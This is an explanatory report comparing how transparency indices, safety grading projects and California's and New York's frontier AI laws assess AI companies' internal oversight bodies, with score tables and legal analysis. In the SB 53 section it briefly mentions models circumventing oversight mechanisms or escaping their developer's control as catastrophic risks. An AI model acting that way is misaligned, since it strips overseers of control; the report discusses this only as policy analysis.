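| IBM | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Writer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 1 |
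| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scorers were easier on oversight than on whistleblowing. In these ten reports, they gave the oversight point to every entry with any content and withheld it only from the three that were blank. On whistleblowing, a partial answer could fail. xAI had promised its staff anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, but Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* records a 0 because the company had not explained how it handles reports or whether anyone outside oversees the process. If the scorers had been as demanding about oversight, Amazon and AI21 might both have scored 0 on it.

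The scoring on whistleblowing was not equally strict for every developer, though. Google earned the point with a passage from its code of conduct that bans retaliation and gives a contact for complaints but doesn't mention external oversight. The rest of the code may mention it.

Adding up the three scores can also mislead. AI21 and OpenAI both got three out of three. AI21 earned its points with the meetings, an admission that it has no formal whistleblower policy, and its commitment to the OECD's AI principles. OpenAI described its advisory group, a whistleblower policy with a 24-hour reporting line, and eight sets of commitments. In its whistleblower answer, OpenAI also said that some matters may go to its board's audit committee, which does not appear in its oversight answer. Details about an oversight body can turn up under another indicator, so it helps to read all three entries for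 a company.

The overall scores add little information about internal oversight, which is worth only one point in 100. Stanford CRFM lists xAI and Midjourney at the bottom with 14 each, while Wan and colleagues report an average of about 41. IBM's 95 reflects how much it discloses about data, computing power, testing and many other subjects, so it is not a grade for the company's AI Ethics Board.

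### What a zero means

A score of 0 means only that a disclosure is missing, so the developer may still have an oversight body. How much a reader can infer from the score depends on who was answering and where they looked.

Meta wrote its own report, so its zero is the clearest case of a company choosing not to answer. The oversight entry in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* is "Not disclosed". Two entries later, under government commitments, Meta cited its Frontier AI Framework and said that it outlines how the company considers risk when deciding whether to release a model. That framework would be a natural place to look for who makes the decision. Amazon earned its point by referring to a similar document, but Meta did not cite the framework in its oversight answer. Its zero may reflect reluctance or just a lack of effort, and in either case it is little evidence of who reviews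 Meta's models.

The index team wrote the entries for Mistral and xAI. Under this indicator, Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* cites only the company's documentation site, which explains to programmers how to use its products. Few companies would describe a governance committee there, so not finding one is weak evidence that Mistral has none.

For xAI, the team searched a more relevant document, the draft risk management framework that the company published in February 2025. A description of oversight would be expected there, but the team found nothing specific. That is fair evidence that xAI had not described an oversight body in its main safety document at the time. After the team had finished scoring, xAI (2025) issued a version of its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework dated December 30, 2025, and states that it complies with California's law on frontier developers.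 An assessment of xAI now would need to use that version rather than rely on the team's score of zero.

Who wrote the report seems to have made a large difference to the score. Six of the seven companies that submitted their own reports earned the point. Of the six companies whose reports the team wrote, only Anthropic earned it, assuming the unofficial scores are right. Companies that agree to take part may simply have more to disclose, but AI21 and Writer gave no supporting document for their oversight answers. If they had declined to take part, the team might well have found nothing and scored the same arrangements zero.

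The scores for Alibaba and DeepSeek need careful reading because the accountability indicators look for review bodies, whistleblower policies and pledges to governments, which are familiar ways for American and European companies to show accountability. A Chinese developer may be accountable mainly to state regulators, through procedures that earn no points on an indicator about committees, and it may describe them only in Chinese. For its entry on how Alibaba acquires training data, the index team relied chiefly on the technical report for the Qwen 3 models, according to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*. Technical reports explain how engineers built a model but seldom record who approved it. If the zeros for these two companies are correct, they show only that the index team found no description of an oversight body in 2025.

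## Using indices that grade the quality of governance

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, AI21's meetings with outside partners and Google's review councils each earn one point. Two other assessments try to grade the quality of such arrangements. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies on an expert panel's judgement. SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, scores companies' safety frameworks against a long list of fixed criteria.

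### How the AI Safety Index works

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers nine companies. Seven outside experts graded them. Six are academics who work on AI or its governance, and the seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says it chose the graders for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

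The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026. Most of it was public: company policies, technical reports, research papers and news coverage. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. They then sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains and gave it to the panel.

Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise, from A+ down to F, against absolute standards rather than on a curve. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator in a domain. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall grade. It published the evidence and a summary of the reviewers' comments, but not individual reviewers' grades.

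The letters follow the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. The institute seems to round down. Anthropic's 2.66 fell just short of the 2.7 needed for a B- and became a C+, and xAI's 0.65 fell just short of the 0.7 needed for a D- and became an F. The published report lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in the results table but as a C+ in the text. The C is consistent with rounding down, since a C+ starts at 2.3.

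### Which indicators concern oversight

Only one of the four indicators in the "Governance & Accountability" domain is about company structure; the other three are about whistleblowing. The structure indicator covers whether a company's legal form lets it put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic and OpenAI have long entries under this indicator. Anthropic's describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members have no financial stake in the company and will eventually be able to choose most of its directors. OpenAI's describes the nonprofit foundation that controls the company and has its own safety and security committee. For Google DeepMind, Meta and the four smaller developers without a special legal form, the panel saw little more than the words "for-profit company".

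Most of the evidence about oversight bodies is in a different domain, Safety Frameworks, under an indicator called risk governance. The institute took this domain's structure from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence, but the institute's own panel did the scoring. The risk governance sheet covers decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, oversight, risk culture and transparency.

This sheet contains much of what the transparency index leaves out. At Meta, for example, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve a model or ask for more testing. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve the decision. The institute's staff added that they could not tell whether the board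 or the trust can veto other decisions.

Risk governance shares its domain with three indicators on how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and the institute doesn't publish grades for individual indicators. So the 2026 edition has no grade for oversight bodies alone. To judge those bodies, a reader has to combine the two domain grades with the reviewers' comments and the evidence sheet.

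### The 2026 grades

| Company | Safety Frameworks | Governance & Accountability | Overall | Reviewers' main points on governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B | C+ (2.66) | Most detailed framework, with a responsible officer and outside reviews; weakened its pledge to pause |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C (2.28) | Leadership can override the safety advisers; whistleblowing record falls short of its policy |
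| Google DeepMind | C | C- | C (2.01) | No clear decision-maker, no audit; complaints of retaliation |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D+ (1.32) | No stated board power over deployment; enforced a non-disparagement agreement |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- (0.88) | No framework; some credit for a safety team |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- (0.87) | No framework; some credit for a safety team; retaliation against a whistleblower |
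| xAI | D | F | F (0.65) | Framework names no decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F (0.47) | No framework; little to evaluate |
| Mistral | F | F | F (0.33) | No framework; little to evaluate |

The reviewers most often criticize the published frameworks for giving no independent person or body clear authority. They called xAI's risk thresholds "effectively non-binding", since a threshold has little effect if nobody is responsible for acting when a model crosses it. The institute advised Google DeepMind to establish who decides, appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit. It could not identify any internal body there that can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

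The whistleblowing evidence gives some idea of how the panel used its discretion. The institute's staff rated each company's policy on 29 items, and the averages out of ten were similar for Anthropic (5.7), Google (5.6), OpenAI (5.4) and Meta (4.7). Yet their domain grades range from B to D+. Company structure and past conduct must account for much of that spread, and reviewers said that Meta's treatment of dissent had lowered its grade. But nobody outside the panel can work out how much of Anthropic's B comes from its trust.

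Most overall scores have changed little since the July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Anthropic's rose from 2.64 to 2.66 and Meta's from 1.06 to 1.32. The institute has since added indicators and a reviewer, so small differences mean little. xAI's fall from 1.23 to 0.65 is harder to attribute to those changes, although xAI also skipped the survey for the first time in 2026. Criticism of oversight has also persisted. In the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), reviewers already listed independent oversight among the basic requirements that companies failed to meet.

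Some of the evidence was old when the panel received it. The risk governance sheet uses xAI's framework of August 2025, although xAI had issued a new one dated December 30. It lists OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 but not the *Frontier Governance Framework* that the company published in May 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, after the panel had graded the company using version 3.2. Anyone who relies on a grade should check whether the version on the sheet is still current.

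### SaferAI's criteria and weights

SaferAI's scores are narrower and easier to break down by criterion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It considers only the companies' safety frameworks, not their research papers or the documentation for individual models. Each criterion is scored from 0%, when the framework does not mention the matter, to 100%, with five steps in between. Firm commitments score higher than statements qualified with "may".

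Governance makes up a quarter of the total. The weights below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a July 2025 sheet of SaferAI's scores for five companies. Criteria within each group count equally.

| Group | Weight within governance | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | An owner for each key risk; a management risk committee that meets regularly; rules for go/no-go decisions; steps for escalating incidents |
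| Advice and challenge | 20% | An executive risk officer; a committee that advises management; risk tracking; people who can challenge management; risk reports to senior management and the board; a central risk function |
| Audit | 20% | Internal audit that covers AI governance; external auditors |
| Oversight | 20% | A board committee that oversees risk decisions; another governing body outside the board |
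| Culture | 10% | Leaders who take risk seriously; staff who do; protection for people who speak up |
| Transparency | 5% | Public reporting on risks; public reporting on governance structure; sharing information with other companies and governments |

SaferAI does not seem to have changed these weights for the later paper. Applying them to the individual scores that Stelling and colleagues report reproduces both Anthropic's governance total of 49% and the "peer ceiling" of 75%, the score a company would get if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion.

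The weights also show how little SaferAI's approach has in common with the transparency index. Reporting on governance structure, the nearest equivalent to the index's oversight point, is worth a third of 5%, or less than 2% of the governance score. The rest is for what the framework commits the company to, though the company must publish those commitments to get credit for them.

The governance scores in the paper's results tables are:

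| Company | Governance score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% |
| G42 | 38% |
| OpenAI | 35% |
| Microsoft | 24% |
| NVIDIA | 23% |
| Amazon | 22% |
| Naver | 17% |
| xAI | 16% |
| Meta | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% |
| Magic | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% |

The paper's discussion section gives figures up to four points higher for several companies, so anyone quoting a score should say which figure they are using. The scores are also getting old. Anthropic's is based on version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and the Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, so those are the ones to check for a current score.

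Scores on individual criteria are more useful than totals for judging or designing an oversight body. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, each have about half of a complete system, but they lack different parts. OpenAI scored 90% for both its Safety Advisory Group and its board committee, but 0% for both an executive risk officer and internal audit. Anthropic scored 75% for both its Responsible Scaling Officer and its trust, but 25% for board committee oversight and 10% for a committee that advises management.

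Some of the best examples come from companies that get less attention. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, was the only company with a dedicated management risk committee. Its members are the chief responsible AI officer, the heads of responsible AI and technology risk, and the general counsel. G42 also commits to annual external audits of whether it follows its framework. Microsoft had the highest score for internal audit. It still got only 50%, because it says its usual corporate audit applies to its framework but doesn't explain whether the auditors test how well the framework controls AI risks.

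The median governance score was 20%, far below the peer ceiling of 75%. The gap was wider than in any of the other three parts of the assessment. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is mainly because companies have not adopted known practices, since banks and airlines have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal audit. In risk analysis, by contrast, the peer ceiling was only 28%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods. If they are right, a company that wants a better oversight body can copy most of what it needs.

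### The transparency point beside the grades

Nine companies have both a result for the transparency index's oversight indicator and a grade from at least one of the other two projects.

| Company | Oversight point, 2025 | Governance & Accountability, 2026 | Safety Frameworks, 2026 | SaferAI governance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | B | B- | 49% |
| OpenAI | 1 | C | C+ | 35% |
| Google | 1 | C- | C | 11% |
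| Amazon | 1 | Not graded | Not graded | 22% |
| Meta | 0 | D+ | C- | 15% |
| xAI | 0 | F | D | 16% |
| Alibaba | 0 (unofficial) | D- | D- | Not graded |
| DeepSeek | 0 (unofficial) | F | F | Not graded |
| Mistral | 0 | F | F | Not graded |

The three companies that earned the point have the panel's three highest grades in both domains, and all five that missed it have lower grades. If the three points had been assigned at random among the eight companies, the chance of this would have been 1 in 56. The match is probably not luck, but it doesn't show that companies with good oversight bodies are the ones that disclose them. Both projects start from published documents, so a company that publishes a lot about its safety work has an advantage in both. And most of the Governance & Accountability domain is about whistleblowing, which has nothing to do with the oversight point.

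SaferAI's scores match the point less well. Google earned the point but has the lowest governance score of the six companies that SaferAI rated, below Meta and xAI, which did not earn it. Timing and wording partly explain this. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that might review its response plans. Version 3.0 replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", according to Stelling and colleagues. SaferAI had given Google 90% for an advisory committee in July 2025, and lowered that score when the names disappeared. Google's overall governance score fell from 16% to 11%. Google described two of the same councils to the transparency index's team in 2025, and they may well be doing the same work as before, but the current framework doesn't commit the company to using them.

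SaferAI's assessment of Amazon supplies some of the detail missing from the company's answer to the transparency index. SaferAI found in the company's framework that when a model exceeds a critical capability threshold, the evaluators report it to the senior vice president in charge of the model team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. This is a reporting line rather than a committee, and readers could not have learned of it from the single point in the index.

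The comparison can't show how often the point goes to a weak arrangement, because AI21, IBM and Writer all earned it and neither of the other projects graded them. The transparency answers are from 2025, SaferAI's paper covers frameworks from around the same time, and the panel looked at evidence up to June 2026, so some of the apparent disagreement between columns may come from companies changing what they do or publish.

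The two grading projects also don't independently confirm each other, because the panel worked partly from SaferAI's evidence and used its headings. They can still disagree, as when SaferAI scored Meta (21%) slightly above Google DeepMind (20%) overall, while the panel put Google well ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute differences like this to their own focus on written commitments, since other assessments also give credit for safety research and model documentation.

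### Objections to grading

Panel grades are hard to check. Reviewers set their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so a company that gets a C- cannot find out which indicator lowered its grade the most. The reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies.

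Fixed criteria reduce this problem but don't remove it. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposed grades for these documents, acknowledges that many of its criteria are hard to measure objectively and that assessing them takes judgement. SaferAI's scores for OpenAI illustrate this. Between July 2025 and the later paper, OpenAI's governance score fell from 38% to 35%, and its scores for people who can challenge management and for external audit both fell from 75% to 50%. Stelling and colleagues record updates to only two frameworks during their analysis, xAI's and Google DeepMind's, so the scorers seem to have changed their assessment of the same OpenAI text.

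SaferAI publishes a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so a reader can at least dispute a particular score. This makes it the better source on how a company has designed its oversight body. The panel is more useful for judging conduct, because its members can mark a company down for something that no rubric covers.

A second objection is that the institute has strong views on policy. In its 2026 report, it argues that companies should keep their promises to pause even if competitors don't, and that self-governance is no longer enough. Companies' retreat from their pledges became the edition's public message, and was the headline of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute's president, Max Tegmark, also speaks about the results. He told Fortune (2025) that reviewers of the previous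 edition found companies' lack of a plan for superintelligence "kind of jarring".

The institute answers that independent experts do the grading. That is fair as far as it goes, but the institute chooses the experts, the indicators and the evidence. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Both belong to the Information Sharing domain, so they affect the overall grade but not the grades for the two domains that concern oversight. Someone who distrusts the institute's politics can ignore the overall grade and use the evidence sheet. A reader's views about pausing affect how far Anthropic's grade should fall for weakening its pledge, but not whether xAI's framework names a decision-maker.

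Both projects depend mainly on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. The five companies that answered its survey also have the five highest overall scores, though Z.ai is only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba, which did not answer. Answering did not guarantee a good grade for Governance & Accountability. Z.ai, which skipped the survey's section on whistleblowing, got an F.

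The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) conceded that norms such as self-governance fit Chinese companies less well. The institute now gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain. These summaries may help reviewers interpret a missing document, but the one for risk governance lists no applicable binding national rules, and reviewers can't learn from a law whether a company has a working committee.

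Stelling and colleagues reply more firmly that companies ought to publish these commitments, and that a low score is therefore a fair criticism of the framework even if the company's private practice is better. This argument works for a regulator or a customer who needs something to hold the company to. It is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a committee is any good, because SaferAI would give a company full credit for promising an external audit even if it then hired a weak auditor.

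Companies may also write their frameworks to score well. A firm could raise its governance score considerably by copying paragraphs from its peers' frameworks, without appointing anyone. Stelling and colleagues accept that public ratings may encourage commitments that are mainly for show. A company outside the five they consider the leading developers has the highest score on 24 of the 65 criteria, and they suggest that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they promise. They are also not fully independent of the companies they grade. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came second on governance.

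A written promise is still more useful than none, because staff, journalists and courts can compare it with what the company does. The panel can take that comparison into account, as it did with Meta's reasonably good whistleblowing policy. Leading developers have so far shown little sign of padding their frameworks to please SaferAI. During SaferAI's assessment, Google DeepMind removed the names of its councils and xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments, and both companies lost points.

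## Meeting rules that ask a developer to describe its governance

A company's promise about its oversight body carries more weight if a state can fine the company for breaking it. California has had such a law since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish how they govern decisions about dangerous models. Neither requires a committee, so a company can comply by truthfully describing a modest arrangement, but it must then follow what it has published.

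### Who California's SB 53 covers

SB 53 is the bill that became California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The governor approved it on September 29, 2025, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists it as Chapter 138 of that year's statutes. The archive entry AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text in an unofficial copy, so a company's lawyers should work from the official one. Coverage depends on three definitions:

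- A frontier model is a foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.
- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or has started to train one.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Only a large frontier developer has to publish a "frontier AI framework", which is a safety framework limited to catastrophic risks. A start-up that crosses the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold has to publish only a short transparency report with each new frontier model. The report gives the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a few similar facts, none of which concern governance. A small laboratory that belongs to a large company can't rely on its own low revenue to avoid publishing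 a framework, because its affiliates' revenue counts too.

### What the framework has to describe

The act lists ten subjects for the framework, and three of them bear directly on oversight bodies.

| Paragraph of section 22757.12(a) | What the developer must describe | What the act leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| (4) | How it reviews risk assessments and the adequacy of mitigations when deciding to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively inside the company | Who reviews, who decides, and how much use is "extensive" |
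| (9) | How it approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes" | What the practices are, and whether anyone independent takes part |
| (10) | How it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of frontier models | Who sees the results and who acts on them |

Paragraph (4) is the most useful of these to an outside reader because it ties the review to a decision. It also covers internal deployment, which the Foundation Model Transparency Index's oversight indicator leaves out. Its weak point is the word "extensively", since a developer could give a new model to a few dozen researchers for a month and reasonably say this was not extensive use. A good framework would set its own threshold, such as a number of users or access to sensitive systems.

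Paragraph (10) covers the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", where "oversight mechanisms" means controls on the model, such as monitoring software. In the index, the same term means a body that reviews the company's decisions. Searching frameworks for the term can therefore mislead, because a framework can use it many times without describing such a body.

The act's definition of catastrophic risk limits what the framework has to cover. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The framework therefore mostly doesn't have to cover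 privacy, bias or the choice of training data. A company with an ethics board like IBM's could comply fully without mentioning the board in its framework.

When a large frontier developer deploys a new frontier model, its transparency report must summarize the risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps the developer took to fulfil its framework. If the framework promises a committee review, the account of those other steps is the natural place to check whether the committee reviewed this particular model. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

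The developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The state's public records law does not give outsiders access to these summaries. This arrangement came from a late amendment which, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, removed the assessments from the public disclosure requirements and gave the state confidential summaries instead.

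### Whether a committee is necessary

SB 53 does not require a committee, a risk officer or a review by the board of directors. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

A developer could address paragraphs (4) and (9) of SB 53 by assigning the work to two people, without any standing group. An invented example of such a clause is: "Before we release a frontier model or use it extensively ourselves, the head of research reviews the risk assessments and safeguards and decides whether to proceed. The head of security checks twice a year that staff have followed this framework." This is poor governance, because the head of research would be judging the work of their own staff. Disclosure under SB 53 lets readers see that weakness,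 but the law doesn't forbid it.

Going further and writing that it has no internal governance practices at all would be risky for a developer under California's enacted text. The text defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" and requires the developer to implement them, and a document with no organizational content hardly fits that definition. Still, the word "whether" in the Assembly's analysis suggests that California might accept such an admission, and the index gives a point for one if it is stated plainly.

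The act's whistleblower provisions come closest to giving directors a role. A large frontier developer must have a channel through which staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. Directors often lack information about what happens below them, so this requirement could matter a good deal in a crisis. But it covers only what employees choose to report, and directors have no duty to meet about the reports.

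### When a description becomes binding

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so a voluntary choice becomes a legal obligation once the developer writes it into the framework. The developer faces a civil penalty if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report a critical safety incident, or makes a prohibited false statement. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring the case.

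The law bans two kinds of false statement. No frontier developer may say anything materially untrue or misleading about the catastrophic risks its frontier models pose or how it manages them. A large frontier developer also may not mislead people about whether and how it follows its framework. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. The penalty section names only large frontier developers, so it sets no fine for a smaller one that breaks the first ban.

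If a company promises in its framework that its safety committee will review every frontier model before deployment, then launches one without that review, it has violated the framework. If it also states in the model's transparency report that the committee approved the model, it has probably made a false statement as well. But if the company had written only that the committee "may" review new models, skipping the review would not have violated the framework.

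The act thus gives companies a reason to draft vaguely. Google DeepMind's replacement of three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" is the kind of edit that lowers a company's legal exposure, whatever the reason for it. A company can also amend a promise that has become inconvenient. It has 30 days to publish a material change with a justification, and the wording doesn't require it to wait before acting on the new version. Anyone who relies on a framework should keep dated copies and compare them, because the removal of a committee is informative even when it is lawful.

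The maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any large frontier developer. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption late in the process, according to the legislature's analysis. A launch delay could easily cost more than the fine, so the stronger deterrent is probably a public lawsuit in which the attorney general compares a company's promises with its conduct.

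### Models below the computing threshold

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of them had advanced the frontier. This raises the question of whether a law that depends on that number would cover all the models that advance the frontier.

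Anthropic almost certainly remains a large frontier developer. The definition covers anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so one model over the threshold is enough, and "most" implies that at least one was. Starting a training run intended to exceed 10^26 operations is also enough, even before the run reaches that threshold. The status does not expire, although the revenue test applies again each year.

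But the duties apply only to a frontier developer's frontier models. The framework has to cover those models, and a transparency report is due only when the company deploys a frontier model. The table applies the definitions to four invented cases, each involving a company with revenue well above $500 million.

| Case | Is the company a large frontier developer? | Must its framework cover this model? |
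|---|---|---|
| It trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations last year and now releases another that used 6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| It trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, then adds 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26 |
| It starts a run that it plans to take to 3 × 10^26 and stops at 5 × 10^25 | Yes | No, unless more training takes the model over the threshold |
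| It has never trained or planned a model above 10^26 | No | No |

In the second case, the total matters because the act counts compute from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as from the original training run. Companies and outside analysts don't always include these later stages, so a published figure for "training compute" may be lower than the legal one. A developer near the threshold needs to keep a running total for each model and everything it builds on top of that model.

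The first case is the important one for oversight because a company can be subject to SB 53 and still have no duty to describe how it reviews its best model, if it trained that model efficiently. The company may choose to apply one framework to all its models, and a reader should check whether it says so. If it doesn't, a statement like "our committee reviews all frontier models" might leave out most of a year's releases if "frontier models" has the act's meaning.

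The whistleblower provisions are broader because they cover catastrophic risk from any foundation model a frontier developer makes. An employee could use the internal channel to report a danger from a model below the threshold, and the report would go to the directors, even though the company's framework does not have to mention that model.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must assess whether the state's definitions of "frontier model" and the two related terms still fit the technology, and recommend changes to the legislature. The legislature would have to pass a new law to move the threshold.

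### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, largely copies SB 53 but gives the state more powers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version repealed and replaced the earlier bill's article. Commentary from 2025 often describes the old text, so a compliance team should check which version a commentary covers.

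The thresholds are the same. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the two laws' scopes identical, apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York. One is that the RAISE Act applies only to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. The amended text from the New York State Senate also repeats California's ten subjects almost word for word, including the review before deployment or extensive internal use. It doesn't require a committee either. The differences that matter for an oversight body are these:

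| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Description required | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each subject |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Quarterly, or another schedule that the state office agrees to |
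| Employee concerns go to directors | At least quarterly | No such clause |
| State power to add disclosure requirements | None for frameworks | Yes, through a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York's requirement to describe governance "in detail" may be the biggest difference between the two laws. A framework with only the statement "an internal committee oversees implementation" describes an approach, which may satisfy California, but it seems less likely to satisfy New York. Most companies will probably publish one framework for both states, so readers in California would also get the detail New York requires. Neither law defines how much detail is enough, but the new office may do so, because it can make rules to implement the act. It may also consider further reporting requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. This power could lead to a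 standard form with questions about who reviews a model, though a rule forcing companies to create a committee would be hard to justify under it.

The RAISE Act also requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and to renew it at least every two years. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and major owners, along with three contacts who take inquiries from the state. Being listed as a contact does not make someone an accountable officer, and the statement contains no information about who reviews models.

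### Testing one published clause

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly with SB 53 in mind. Readers can test the framework's statement that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle."

| SB 53 subject | What the clause supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Review as part of the decision to deploy | A period for assessment that includes the time before release | Whether an assessment always comes before release, who reviews it, and who decides |
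| Review before extensive internal use | Wording broad enough to include this stage | Whether staff can start using a model before anyone has assessed it |
| Internal governance practices | Nothing | Who checks that the assessments took place |

The duty applies to the framework as a whole, so no single sentence has to satisfy the entire act, but the test still shows a reader what to look for next. The decision process in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* supplies several of the missing details. Under it, senior staff review and the company's leadership decides, which covers most of what paragraph (4) requires. A reader would still need to check whether the process applies before extensive internal use.

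The two passages also differ in how easily a court could enforce them. OpenAI could hardly break a promise that assessments "may" take place. But if the decision process is part of the framework that OpenAI publishes to comply with SB 53, a launch that bypassed the senior staff's recommendation could be a violation. Someone drafting a framework can test each sentence by asking what the company would have to do to break it. If no action would break it, the sentence tells outsiders very little.

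### Federal attempts to override the state laws

The federal government has been trying to override state AI laws, which could end these duties. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order doesn't override state laws by itself, so the administration would still need a court or Congress to do that.

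Two proposals in Congress would go further. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state laws, in exchange for imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act should start on schedule.

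The Senate's approach would replace a duty to describe internal review with a government power to stop a release. If Congress instead overrode the state laws and put little in their place, companies could leave their frameworks online, but neither state could fine them for breaking a promise. Under its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so some work for the government may already be exempt.

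### Voluntary frameworks

A company can ignore a voluntary framework without being fined, but lying in response to one can still be illegal. SB 53's ban on false statements extends beyond the documents the act requires. On its face, it covers anything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, including an answer to the OECD or to a transparency index. A large frontier developer that invents a committee in a voluntary report could therefore be fined up to $1 million.

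**The Hiroshima framework.** The OECD's reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct has the widest participation. The OECD launched version 2.0 in late May 2026, and organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September, compared with 25 published in 2025. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) lists seven themes, the fourth of which is "organisational governance and incident management". The new version is meant to attract smaller firms and organisations elsewhere in the AI supply chain, so many answers may come from companies that do not train frontier models.

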